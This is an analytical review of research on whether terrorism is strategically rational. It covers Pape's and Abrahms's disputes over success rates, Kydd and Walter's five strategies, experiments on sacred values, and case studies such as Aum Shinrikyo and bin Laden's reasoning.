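These effects are hard to measure because governments choose when to be harsh and when to make concessions. An army may impose a curfew because it expects violence, and the curfew will then appear to have caused the violence that follows. A government may also make concessions when talks are going well and attacks would have fallen anyway. Controlling for recent attacks solves only part of this problem, because officials also act on intelligence that researchers can't see.

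Attacks can fall without anyone being deterred. Benmelech and colleagues mention a 2005 study by Kaplan and others in which suicide attacks fell after arrests but rose after targeted killings. An arrested militant can't carry out an attack, whether or not the arrest frightens anyone else. *Effective Counterterrorism*, a review by van Um and a co-author, uses the same study to illustrate how hard it is to establish that a policy caused a change in terrorism.

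*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), which pooled the airport security studies, found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. In 2023, reviewers still reported significant gaps in research on criminal justice measures. In 2025, researchers were only beginning to map the evidence on measures that make attacks harder to carry out.

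## Whether terrorism serves its stated political ends

Attackers who avoid guarded targets are choosing sensibly among possible attacks, but this doesn't show that attacking at all is a sensible way to pursue their cause. A group could plan every bombing well and still rely on a method that almost never achieves the group's stated goals.

Abrahms, drawing partly on Crenshaw's essays of 1988 and 1990, divides the strategic model of terrorism into three assumptions. The first is that a group has fairly stable political goals, which it sets out in its platform. The second is that it weighs the likely political results of at least its most obvious options. The third is that it chooses terrorism only if it expects terrorism to work better than alternatives such as elections or strikes. Crenshaw helped to found this approach, but she also wrote in the 1980s that terrorist organisations do not reach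 their long-term ideological goals and that terrorism is therefore "objectively a failure".

### Five ways an attack could help a cause

Terrorists are usually too weak to take what they want by force, so an attack must work by changing what other people believe. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) treats attacks as costly signals, meaning actions that require more sacrifice than a bluffer would accept.

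Suppose a group loses 20 units of value by carrying out a campaign of attacks, and the campaign raises its chance of winning a concession by 50 percentage points. A group that values the concession at 100 expects to gain 50, which is more than it loses, so it attacks. A group that values the concession at 10 expects to gain only 5, so it doesn't attack. A government that sees the campaign can therefore infer that the group values the concession highly. It could infer much less from a written threat, because either group could easily make one.

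Kydd and Walter distinguish five strategies by whom the group is trying to persuade and of what.

| Strategy | Audience | What the group wants the audience to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The enemy government | Holding out will cost more than giving way |
| Intimidation | The population | The group can punish disobedience and the government can't stop it |
| Provocation | People on the group's own side | The government is brutal and nobody can deal with it |
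| Spoiling | The enemy government | Moderates on the group's side won't keep a peace agreement |
| Outbidding | People on the group's own side | This group is more determined than its rivals |

Each strategy depends on particular conditions. Attrition works best against a state that has little at stake, can't retaliate freely and tolerates losses badly. The United States left Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of its servicemen in 1983, which Kydd and Walter attribute to its marginal interest in the country. Provocation requires a government capable of "middling levels of brutality", because a genocidal government would destroy the people the group hopes to recruit and a scrupulous one wouldn't be provoked. Spoilers have reason to attack when peace is close. Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister met the American national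 security adviser.

These are real predictions, but the list as a whole fits opposite outcomes, since attrition has worked if a government withdraws after an attack and provocation has worked if it invades. Kydd and Walter think the attacks of September 11 probably served both strategies. Part of their evidence for provocation is a November 2004 videotape in which Osama bin Laden boasts that it was "easy for us to provoke this administration". Afghanistan and Iraq had already been invaded by then, and he had an obvious reason to present the invasions as his plan. Kydd and Walter also suspect that he expected Afghanistan to be hard to invade, which fits attrition better.

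A stricter test would predict a group's strategy from its aims. Talibova and Wayne (2017) take this approach in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*. They expect groups with limited aims to choose attrition, because these groups want a better bargain with the state, and groups with maximalist aims to choose provocation, because they want to grow until they can take what they want by force.

### Pape's evidence on suicide campaigns

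The best-known evidence for attrition comes from Pape's 2003 paper, *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, and 2005 book, *Dying to Win*. Pape set out to explain why suicide attacks became more common while terrorism in general declined, from 666 incidents in 1987 to 274 in 1998. The book's dataset covers all 315 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2003 that Pape could find.

Pape bases his case for a strategic explanation on the timing, targets and results of attacks. Of the 315 attacks, 301 belonged to 18 organised campaigns, whereas attacks driven by despair or hatred alone should be scattered. Every campaign was against a democracy, which Pape expects to be more sensitive to casualties and less free to retaliate, and every campaign aimed to remove military forces from land the attackers regarded as their homeland. Pape counts six of eleven campaigns as followed by significant policy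 changes, and concludes that groups adopted the method largely because they had learned that it works. He also finds that no campaign made a democracy give up a goal central to its wealth or security.

Ashworth, Clinton, Meirowitz and Ramsay objected in 2008 that a sample made up only of suicide campaigns can't show what causes them. If every conflict involved a foreign occupation, every suicide campaign would too, and the pattern would not show that occupation causes such campaigns. A researcher has to compare how often suicide campaigns arise with and without an occupation. Pape replied that the dataset was not a sample, because it contained every known case. The critics answered that this didn't help, because the cases still all had the same outcome.

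The critics are right about the dataset alone, but the book contains some of the missing information. The book lists 58 occupations by democracies, nine of which produced suicide terrorism. Predicting a suicide campaign in every one would therefore have been wrong 49 times. Occupation could still raise the risk, because Pape found no campaign without one. But that finding depends on a definition of occupation broad enough to include American troops in Saudi Arabia, whose government had accepted them.

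The same gap weakens the success rate, because a rate of about one half is impressive only if similar groups that avoided suicide attacks did worse, and Pape's cases don't include such groups. Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, adds that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey. Abrahms also finds Pape's standard of success too generous. Pape counts Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167% in the same period.

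### How often groups get what they ask for

To avoid picking famous victories, Abrahms studied all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Standard reference works attributed 42 policy objectives to them. Abrahms rated each outcome as a total, partial or limited success or as no success, and counted total and partial successes as victories. He was lenient in some ways, crediting terrorism with every victory, even where a peace process might have contributed, and not penalising groups for making their situation worse.

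Only three objectives out of 42 qualified, or 7%. Including limited successes raises the figure to 17%. For comparison, Abrahms cites a success rate of 34% for economic sanctions, which few people consider a strong weapon. This table is a tally of Abrahms's ratings:

| | Objectives | Victories |
|---|---|---|
| *By aim* | | |
| Territory | 8 | 3 |
| A new political system, or the target's destruction | 25 | 0 |
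| Other | 9 | 0 |
| *By main target* | | |
| Military or diplomatic | 14 | 3 |
| Civilian | 28 | 0 |

(Abrahms gives 22 as the total in the second row, leaving out three limited successes.)

Abrahms concludes that the choice of target matters most, because groups that mainly attacked civilians never won, even when they wanted only territory. The evidence for this is thinner than the table suggests, because only two groups won the three victories. Hezbollah drove first international peacekeepers and then Israel out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers gained control of part of Sri Lanka, which they later lost. Nine of the 28 groups mainly attacked military or diplomatic targets, so two groups drawn at random would both come from those nine about one time in ten.

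Later work reaches similar conclusions. The review *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports Abrahms's finding that governments are much less likely to make concessions when militants attack civilians, even after controlling for each side's strength and the size of the group's demands. The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* cites a count in which 4% of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands.

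Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology, in which observers infer a person's goals from the effects of the person's actions. For example, a boy whose mother closes the door notices that the room is quieter and concludes that she wanted quiet. People who see an attack kill civilians and spread fear similarly conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society. They then see no point in conceding territory, even if territory is all the attackers want.

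Russian opinion about Chechnya is one of Abrahms's cases. During the first Chechen war, in 1994–1996, Russians preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. In September 1999 bombs in apartment buildings killed 229 people, and the government blamed Chechens, although nobody has definitively established who did it. Afterwards Russians preferred continued fighting by two to one. Only 15% now thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, which according to Abrahms was still their aim. The bombings may not explain all of this change, because Vladimir Putin was also telling Russians that independence was no longer the issue.

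Groups can choose carefully and still have a low success rate, just as a gambler can take a good bet and lose. Abrahms borrows the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which means achieving one's goals, and procedural rationality, which concerns how one reaches a decision. The 2006 study tests only substantive rationality.

### Seven puzzles and an alternative goal

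In the 2008 article, Abrahms argues that the problem goes beyond poor results. Seven common habits of terrorist groups seem to contradict the strategic model:

1. They don't achieve their political goals by attacking civilians.
2. They don't treat terrorism as a last resort. Italian groups in the 1960s and early 1970s used it from the beginning of a wave of protest, when they could have protested legally.
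3. They reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades said they wanted a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. When Israel offered Gaza and most of the West Bank in January 2001, they responded with a wave of attacks.
4. Their political goals keep changing.
5. They often don't say who they are or what they want. Unknown perpetrators carried out 64% of attacks between 1968 and the time of the study.
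6. Groups with the same goals fight each other. In the mid-1980s the Tamil Tigers concentrated on destroying other Tamil organisations instead of attacking the Sri Lankan government.
7. They carry on after long failure, or after their original grievance has gone.

Abrahms infers that the model assigns terrorists the wrong goal, and that most of them want solidarity with other members. In interviews, 1,100 Turkish militants were ten times more likely to say they had joined because their friends were members than because of the group's ideology. A study of 516 detainees at Guantánamo Bay found that knowing a member of al-Qaida predicted involvement in terrorism better than believing in jihad did. In another set of interviews, nearly half of the IRA members were unaware of discrimination against Catholics in Northern Ireland, a central complaint in the organisation's statements.

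This is good evidence about how people join but weaker evidence about what they want, since people also join churches and trade unions through friends and may still care about religion or wages. The Guantánamo sample consists entirely of detainees, so it can't show how many people with friends in al-Qaida didn't join. Recruits also don't usually decide when to bomb or negotiate. Kydd and Walter accept that volunteers for suicide attacks have various motives, including revenge and money for their families, but argue that political goals determine whether and how the organisation fights.

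In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) reply that a strategic account can explain all seven puzzles if it includes a group's internal dynamics, particularly the relationship between leaders and their constituents. Kydd and Walter's list also makes some of the puzzles less strange. A group that rejects a compromise may be spoiling a deal that would benefit its moderate rivals. Two groups with the same platform may fight over which will lead the movement. An unclaimed bombing can provoke a crackdown even though it can't communicate a demand.

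These explanations are plausible, but they change the model. A leader who wrecks a good offer to keep control of the movement is acting strategically to hold power, whereas in the strategic model that Abrahms tested, groups act to advance their political platform. A model that allows either goal rules out far less behavior.

### Were the standards and comparisons fair?

Pape and Abrahms disagree partly about what counts as success. Pape gives credit for any substantial move toward the attackers' goals. Abrahms measures outcomes against the whole stated objective. Despite some progress on civil and political rights, he gives the Basque group ETA no credit because it did not win an independent state.

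Groups may also value results short of victory. Abrahms agrees that terrorism often achieves intermediate aims, such as publicity, but deliberately excludes them from his count. Palestinian militants killed eleven members of Israel's Olympic team in Munich in 1972, and about two years later Yasser Arafat addressed the United Nations General Assembly. If that attention brought the Palestinians closer to a state, the progress would not show up in a study that counts only statehood as success. But an intermediate aim has strategic value only if achieving it makes the final goal more likely, and decades later there was still no independent Palestinian state.

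The most important omission is a comparison with the group's alternatives. A low success rate counts against the strategic model only if another method would have worked better. In the payoff example, the committed agent gave the cause a weight of 1,000 and faced an expected cost of 4. Even with a 7% chance of success, attacking is worth 70 − 4 = 66 to that agent, far better than doing nothing.

Comparing terrorists with peaceful protesters is difficult because groups may turn to terrorism when they are weak and their cause is already unpopular, and such groups would fail more often whatever they did. Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) reduces this problem by comparing rebels who used terrorism in civil wars with rebels who did not, controlling for factors that might influence both the choice of terrorism and the outcome. Wars involving terrorism lasted longer, but the rebels who used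 it were generally less likely to achieve their larger political aims. Terrorism seemed to do less badly against democracies, but it did not bring victory there either.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that governments were more likely to give way to peaceful ones. Together with Fortna's results, this makes it hard to argue that terrorism is the best available way for a group to achieve its stated goals. Neither study is conclusive, because a group's leaders may know about weaknesses that don't appear in the data. Terrorism may also help a group survive even while it makes victory less likely, which would fit Fortna's finding about longer wars.

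### When supporters win and the group loses

*Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo 2024) asks who is supposed to benefit from terrorism. It treats the terrorist organisation as an agent working for supporters who supply money, shelter and status but do none of the fighting. In its model, the government, the supporters and the terrorist organisation each have a preferred policy and are worse off the further the actual policy is from it.

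Suppose policies run from 0 to 10. The government wants 0, the supporters want 3 and the terrorists want 10. If the government sets the policy at 0, the supporters are 3 points from what they want. They don't want the terrorists to take over, because a policy of 10 would leave them 7 points away. But they can still pressure the government to move by funding attacks for a while, or threatening to. If it moves to 2, the supporters are only 1 point away and stop funding attacks. The terrorists are still 8 points away, and now they are short of money.

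This campaign failed to achieve the terrorists' aims, but it worked for their supporters as long as the concession was worth more to them than the money and suffering involved. Supporters may even prefer a more extreme organisation, because people who care intensely about the cause will fight for less pay.

Coe and colleagues find this pattern in the campaigns of Hamas and the Provisional IRA. Each government sometimes made concessions that satisfied supporters but not the group, after which support and violence fell. Consistent with the theory, supporters said that violence had won the concessions and now had to be restrained to keep them. The researchers chose two cases in which supporters had fairly moderate aims and could influence the group, so the results don't show how common the pattern is. The model also assumes that terrorists won't attack without support, which the researchers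 acknowledge is untrue of groups with savings or income from crime.

Abrahms had considered a version of this objection in 2006 and rejected it, arguing that terrorists and moderates usually have the same goals and disagree only about violence. Pape says much the same in defence of a lenient standard. Researchers could help settle this by surveying supporters and comparing what they want with what the group's leaders want.

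### When an extreme goal is itself a means

Barbara Walter, who co-wrote *The Strategies of Terrorism*, took the argument further in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017). She asks why groups with radical Islamist ideologies did so well in recent civil wars, although most people in those countries held more moderate views. She argues that an extreme ideology can help a rebel leader compete with other groups, even if the leader doesn't believe in it.

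Walter identifies three problems that ideology can ease. Most people would rather let others do the fighting, and an ideology that promises rewards beyond money gives them a reason to take part. Leaders can't watch every fighter, so they benefit from an ideology that attracts people who stay loyal without supervision. Supporters fear that a leader will become corrupt or betray them after winning, and a leader who publicly accepts strict and burdensome rules seems less likely to do so.

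If Walter is right, a leader can adopt an extreme goal as a means to some other end. An observer who takes the ideology at face value will then predict the leader's behaviour badly, because a true believer should keep the ideology when it becomes a liability, whereas an opportunist should moderate it or drop it. But the strategy works only if there are some sincere believers for the ideology to attract, and they may make it dangerous for the leader to change course later.

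### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Researchers have attributed at least four goals to terrorist groups: their stated political aims, solidarity, the survival and power of the organisation, and whatever their supporters will pay for. They have defended each by pointing out that it would make the groups' behaviour rational. This is circular if they then use the goal to explain the same behaviour.

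The difficulty is that an attack reflects a goal, a belief about the odds and any benefits of taking part, all at once. Suppose someone attacks whenever

$$wq + s > pc$$

where $wq$ is the weight of the cause times the perceived chance of success, $s$ is the value of comradeship gained by taking part, and $pc$ is the expected cost of capture, here 4. A devoted realist with $w = 1000$ and $q = 0.005$ attacks, because 5 is more than 4. So does a mild supporter with $w = 10$ who wrongly puts the chance of success at 0.5. So does someone who cares nothing for the cause but values the company at 5. Their behaviour is identical, and an observer who assumes any one of these explanations will find that it fits.

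They would react differently to a change in circumstances:

| | Learns that the chance of success is 0.005 | Comrades leave, so $s$ falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Devoted realist | Continues | Continues |
| Mistaken supporter | Stops | Continues |
| Seeker of company | Continues | Stops |

Abrahms argues that fighters should form accurate views of their opponents after a few years of war, so groups that keep fighting through decades of failure can't simply be overestimating their chances. This assumes that fighters learn well. Abrahms later gave more attention to mistaken expectations in *Why Terrorists Overestimate the Odds of Victory*, published with Karolina Lula in 2012.

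The two earlier Abrahms articles also show that whether terrorism seems to work depends on which goal it is judged against. The 2006 article measures success against groups' stated objectives, which it treats as a generally stable and reliable guide to what they intend. The 2008 article argues that these objectives are unstable and that most members joined for something else. If the 2008 article is right, the 7% figure is the rate at which groups achieved goals that many of their members didn't much care about. It would still show that terrorism is a poor way to win political demands, but not that terrorists choose badly.

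Kydd and Walter assume the opposite. They mention the view that some groups have become businesses that care mainly about their own wealth and power, but reply in a footnote that all organisations seek these things to further their political objectives. That may be true of many groups, but a researcher who assumes it from the start can't use a pattern of attacks to confirm it.

Private records can provide more independent evidence than public statements, which groups write for an audience. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* describes a RAND study of the accounts of al-Qaida in Iraq in Anbar province. Each extra $2,700 that the provincial administration sent to a local branch was associated with about one more attack, so the money helped fund violence. Yet wages made up most of the group's costs, and it also paid imprisoned members and the families of the dead, using money that could have funded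 further attacks. These payments might have expressed loyalty to comrades or been a practical way to keep fighters from leaving. To distinguish between these motives, a researcher could check whether the group kept paying families when it no longer needed recruits.

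## When sacred values or false beliefs override calculation

Researchers who call terrorism rational usually look for a goal that makes it sensible, such as victory, companionship or power. Finding such a goal doesn't help if the model is wrong about which trade-offs people will accept or what they believe. Some people refuse to trade their cause for anything else, so a better offer can make them angrier instead of more willing to accept. Others weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way but start from false beliefs, so an observer who uses the true odds will predict the wrong choice.

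### Offers that increase opposition

In laboratory experiments, people often react with outrage when a researcher asks them to trade a sacred value for money. But most of these experiments used North American students and unrealistic scenarios, and the students' commitments were fairly easy to change. Some researchers concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred", meaning that people will compromise once the price is high enough.

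Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on people with a stake in a dispute. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some said that no benefit to their people could justify them. These participants, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

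Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table describes one experiment per group.

| | Settlers | Students | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees can settle only in a Palestinian state |
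| Added benefit | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence |
| Symbolic concession | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Israel symbolically recognises the legitimacy of the right of return |

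The symbolic concessions required the other side to give up something sacred, but they added nothing material. Under the settlers' basic deal, for example, Israel already took in no refugees, so it gained nothing practical when Palestinians gave up the claim to return.

Non-absolutist settlers and students reacted as the rational choice model predicts, becoming less angry and less supportive of violent opposition when a deal included the added benefit. Absolutists in all three groups became angrier and more supportive of violence. Because the researchers assigned the deals at random, the added benefit itself must have caused these reactions. Absolutists also reacted badly to the promise of a life free of violence, so an insultingly small payment can't be the whole explanation.

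Symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' opposition. They cut the odds that a student would feel intense anger and disgust by 48%, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack by the same amount. If 30% of refugees would otherwise have felt joy, that reduction would lower the share to about 18%. The concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would bring peace, so they seem to have worked in some other way. In 2006, Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told an interviewer that Israel should apologise for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, and that the two sides could then discuss negotiating over the right of return.

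These are answers to survey questions. Nobody had to give up land or pick up a weapon, and participants could say that no price was high enough without losing anything. Some of the results on violence are even further from what participants would do themselves, because they are predictions of how much their own group would support violent opposition. Still, Ginges and colleagues showed that calling a value sacred goes with a distinctive reaction to incentives, which would be surprising if the word only expressed a strong preference.

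The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that material offers also backfired for values that initially had no religious content, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability.

### Can a richer utility function absorb the finding?

Giving the cause a very large weight does not explain these results. Suppose a person values losing Jerusalem at −1,000 and a payment at +10. The deal is worth −990 with the payment, slightly better than −1,000 without it. If Jerusalem is instead a supreme value, in Bernholz's sense, the payment can only break ties and should make no difference. Neither model predicts that the payment will make the deal *worse*.

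An economist could repair the model by assuming that people dislike being treated as if they were for sale. The value of a deal might then be

$$U = m - L - km$$

where $m$ is the material benefit, $L$ is the loss of the sacred value, and $k$ is how insulting the person finds each unit of benefit. For someone with $k = 0$, a payment of 10 improves the deal by 10. For someone with $k = 3$, it makes the deal worse by 20. A symbolic concession reduces $L$, perhaps because giving something up is less humiliating when the enemy has to do it too.

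The repaired model fits all the main results, but only because the formula was built using the experiments' findings. It also breaks a restriction that keeps the model falsifiable, that utility should attach to outcomes and not to acts. It assigns different utilities to the same land and money depending on whether someone offers the money as a price or as a gift.

Researchers could still test it. If the exchange itself offends people, the same money should cause less anger when it arrives a year earlier with no conditions. They could also estimate $k$ in one dispute and use it to predict reactions in another. A similar approach already works, since participants' answers about whether any benefit could justify a compromise predicted whether an added benefit would make them more or less opposed to it.

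So *some* utility function can accommodate sacred values, as one can for almost any behaviour. But governments usually rely on a version of the model in which larger material rewards make people more willing to compromise, and that version gives the wrong prediction for absolutists. Their behaviour doesn't change in the expected direction when incentives change. The model may still predict their choice of methods. Ginges and colleagues asked which deals people would oppose, not how they would fight, and someone who would never sell Jerusalem might still prefer an unguarded target to a guarded one.

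### The devoted actor

The anthropologist Scott Atran builds a broader theory on these findings in *The Devoted Actor* (2016). He describes people who are unconditionally committed to a sacred cause and whose identity has fused with that of a group. They feel at one with the group, so they see a threat to it as a threat to themselves. Atran argues that such people make sacrifices without regard to the likely risks and rewards, and that this helps weak groups hold out against much stronger enemies.

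If so, an observer who counts only weapons and money will misjudge who will keep fighting. Atran (2025) notes in *What Sustains Wars* that American officials overestimated the Afghan army and underestimated Ukraine's. The director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, and called this "a bad assessment". Atran also doubts that threatening devoted actors with unbearable losses will deter them.

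The historical examples are less decisive. Atran attributes Britain's refusal to negotiate in 1940 largely to devotion to the nation and its values, but acknowledges that Britain had some hope of preventing an invasion and that Hitler might not have kept an agreement. A government that cared only about survival could have fought on for those reasons.

Several studies test the theory more directly. Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016), in *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*, interviewed 260 Moroccans from areas with a history of militancy and measured their sacred values, their fusion with a group and their willingness to make sacrifices. They report that the results support the theory, and that a second study in a very different setting does too. Atran, Gómez and colleagues, in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, combined online studies with research among fighters on the front line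 against Islamic State. Fighters' statements about sacrifice are more credible than students' because fighters have already risked their lives. But research at the front leaves out people with the same values who stayed at home, so it can't show how well those values predict who will fight.

Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of calculation in the brain in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*. They studied 146 Muslim men from Barcelona's Pakistani community and selected those with the most radical views. The 30 who took part in the experiment all supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group behind the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. Each man lay in a brain scanner and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing he was to fight and die for six values he held sacred and six he did not. The researchers counted a value as sacred if the man refused any material incentive to give it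 up and other people's opinions didn't sway him.

When the men considered their sacred values, they had less activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to weighing costs and consequences. Hamid and colleagues take this as evidence that people decide about sacred values differently. But an easy calculation may also need little brain activity. The men's ratings for sacred values averaged 6.59 out of 7, and someone who cares enormously about one outcome doesn't have to think for long. The researchers took reaction times into account, which strengthens their case but doesn't show that no weighing took place.

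In another part of the experiment, Hamid and colleagues showed the men invented ratings and said they were the average opinion of Barcelona's Pakistani community. When these were lower than a man's own ratings for his sacred values, one of the same brain regions became more active the more open he was to influence from his peers. The researchers suggest that peers might make people more flexible about how they defend a sacred value, even if no payment would make them give it up.

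The evidence has two general weaknesses. Most of it concerns what people say they would do, and the samples are limited. Hamid and colleagues scanned only 30 men and deliberately had no comparison group. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and identity, points out that this study and a related one, *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018), both selected participants for their extreme views, so their findings may not apply to other people. In *Devoted Actor as Parochial Altruist*, Sheikh et al. (2014), who are members of the same research team, call the data they collected in Lebanon exploratory and write that they need a much more robust set to make predictions.

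Even with better data, sacred values alone would be a poor way to identify attackers. More than half of the Palestinian students in the 2007 study were absolutists, and very few of them can have later attacked anyone. Ginges and Atran think perhaps the greatest challenge for their field is to explain how sacred causes spread through a population and move a usually small part of it to violence.

### Aum Shinrikyo

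Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, shows how capable people can act on bizarre beliefs about the world. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, it had at most about 10,000 members in Japan, about 1,100 of whom lived in its communes. Its senior members included doctors, lawyers and scientists, many of them graduates of elite universities. It used its tax-exempt income to fund a weapons programme that ran for about five years.

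The group's founder, Asahara Shoko, at first taught that it could save the world from catastrophe if enough people became enlightened. But its harsh demands put most people off. In February 1990, Asahara and other members stood for parliament and lost badly. He blamed a conspiracy, and within months he was teaching that a final war between good and evil was inevitable and that only his followers would survive it.

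Sound reasoning can make someone more confident in a false belief if it starts from another false belief. Suppose an unpopular leader thinks there is a 50% chance of a conspiracy against him, when in fact there is none. He would be certain to lose the election if there were a conspiracy, but he thinks he is popular enough to have only a 25% chance of losing otherwise. After he loses, he should raise his estimate of the chance of a conspiracy to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. Someone who knew that he was unpopular would have expected him to lose either way, and would learn almost nothing about a conspiracy from the result.

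Other beliefs changed how members valued the consequences of violence. Asahara taught that anyone who opposed the group would spend ages in hell, and that killing such people saved them from this fate. Nakagawa Tomomasa, a doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help murder a lawyer who was investigating the group. Members also kidnapped people who had left, believing they were rescuing them. An observer who knew only that the group wanted to save the world would have predicted none of this, but could have predicted some of it by also knowing what members believed about hell.

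The group was much worse at choosing means. Its repeated attempts to use biological weapons on the public between 1990 and 1993 failed. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) says that its interest in exotic weapons involved a great deal of fantasy, and that it tried, often unsuccessfully, to use every chemical or biological weapon it managed to produce. Overestimating the chance of success might explain the first few failures, but a group that ranked weapons by results should have learned from them. Members also sang songs in praise of sarin, the nerve gas they later used, and treated it as sacred. The weapons seem to have appealed to them for reasons other than their chance of success, so false beliefs are only part of the explanation.

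Some of its attacks had more ordinary aims. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to attack judges hearing a case that involved the group, killing seven people. In March 1995 Asahara learned that the police were about to raid the group. Two days later, members released sarin on trains at the subway station next to police headquarters, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to the Project's profile, they were most likely trying to disrupt the police. If so, they badly misjudged the result. Two days after the attack, the police raided the group's buildings and arrested hundreds of members, and 80% to 90% of the membership left.

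It is also unclear how far the beliefs caused the violence. The group's leaders covered up a member's accidental death in 1988, and when another member planned to reveal it, Asahara had him killed. The motive was a familiar one, avoiding a scandal, and Asahara developed the teaching that killing could save the victim largely to justify this murder. Someone who knew the group's doctrine beforehand would therefore not have predicted the first murder, though the doctrine would have helped them predict later ones. Asahara may also have been close to mental collapse by 1995, in which case sound reasoning from false beliefs describes his followers better than him.

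Aum Shinrikyo's choice of weapons depended on its own beliefs and obsessions, so it was a poor guide to what groups with different beliefs would do. Reader reports that American security agencies had not heard of the group before the subway attack, although Asahara had been speaking publicly about sarin since 1993. After the attack, many officials assumed that other terrorists would also turn to chemical and biological weapons. The United States spent billions of dollars preparing for this, but the attackers of September 11, 2001 used hijacked planes.

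### Why militants expect to win

Militants can misjudge their chances of success without believing in a final war. Caplan suspected that suicide attackers misjudge theirs, and Abrahms and Lula (2012) attribute such errors to false analogies that terrorist leaders draw from guerrilla campaigns. Because attacks on soldiers have sometimes forced a stronger power to withdraw, leaders conclude that attacks on civilians will do the same. Abrahms and Lula consider this an ordinary error, since all kinds of people reason from famous examples and even political scientists confuse the two types of campaign.

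Their main evidence is a set of 98 interviews, letters and declarations by Osama bin Laden from 1994 to 2004, in which they counted the past campaigns he cited as signs that his own would succeed. All 65 of his references to campaigns by non-state groups were to guerrilla campaigns against troops. He most often cited those that drove the Soviet Union out of Afghanistan, peacekeepers out of Lebanon and the United States out of Somalia. After September 11 the United States increased its forces in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold, the opposite of what he wanted.

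Palestinian groups made a similar argument in 2000, after Hezbollah's attacks on Israeli soldiers led Israel to leave southern Lebanon. The leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad said the chances of victory were better in Palestine than in Lebanon. Over the next few years, attacks on Israeli civilians moved Israeli voters to the right, and Israel reoccupied most of the West Bank.

A leader who wants to encourage supporters has reason to mention famous victories, whatever he privately expects. Abrahms and Lula tried to address this by including bin Laden's private statements, but he may have wanted to encourage the people he wrote to as well. Most of the victories available to cite also come from guerrilla campaigns. A stronger test would compare leaders who attacked civilians with leaders who knew the same examples but did not. Che Guevara, for instance, led a guerrilla campaign and warned that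 terrorism was generally ineffective and could turn people against a revolution.

Learning the true odds may lead a casual agent to give up, but a committed one may only change its method. Suppose a committed agent believes that attacks on civilians have a 0.4 chance of success and attacks on soldiers a 0.3 chance, with equal risks of capture. A rational choice model predicts that it will attack civilians. If the agent then learns that attacks on civilians have only a 0.05 chance of success, the model predicts that it will switch to attacking soldiers rather than give up violence.

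Bin Laden may have changed his mind in this way. Abrahms and Lula report that in the months before his death he ordered his lieutenants not to target Western civilians. This suggests that even a leader with an extreme goal can learn from failure, though it took bin Laden about ten years.

### Telling a refusal from a mistake

From the outside, someone who rejects a generous offer because the issue is sacred may look just like someone who rejects it because he expects to win. They should respond differently to later events:

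| | Treats the issue as sacred | Overestimates the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The other side adds money to its offer | Opposition grows | Opposition shrinks |
| The other side makes a purely symbolic sacrifice | Opposition shrinks | Little change |
| Convincing evidence shows that fighting will fail | Little change | Accepts an offer or changes method |

The experiments by Ginges and colleagues support the first two predictions about sacred values. The third follows from Atran's theory, but survey experiments can't really test it.

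Overconfidence can block a deal even when nothing sacred is at stake. Suppose two sides are fighting over something worth 100 to each, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The rebels think they have a 70% chance of winning, so they won't accept less than 60. The government thinks the rebels have a 10% chance, so it won't offer more than 20. If both knew that the true chance was 30%, any offer between 20 and 40 would leave both better off than fighting. But if the rebels considered all of it sacred, better information wouldn't produce a deal. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics often have both sacred values that rule out compromise and overconfidence that makes bargaining fail.

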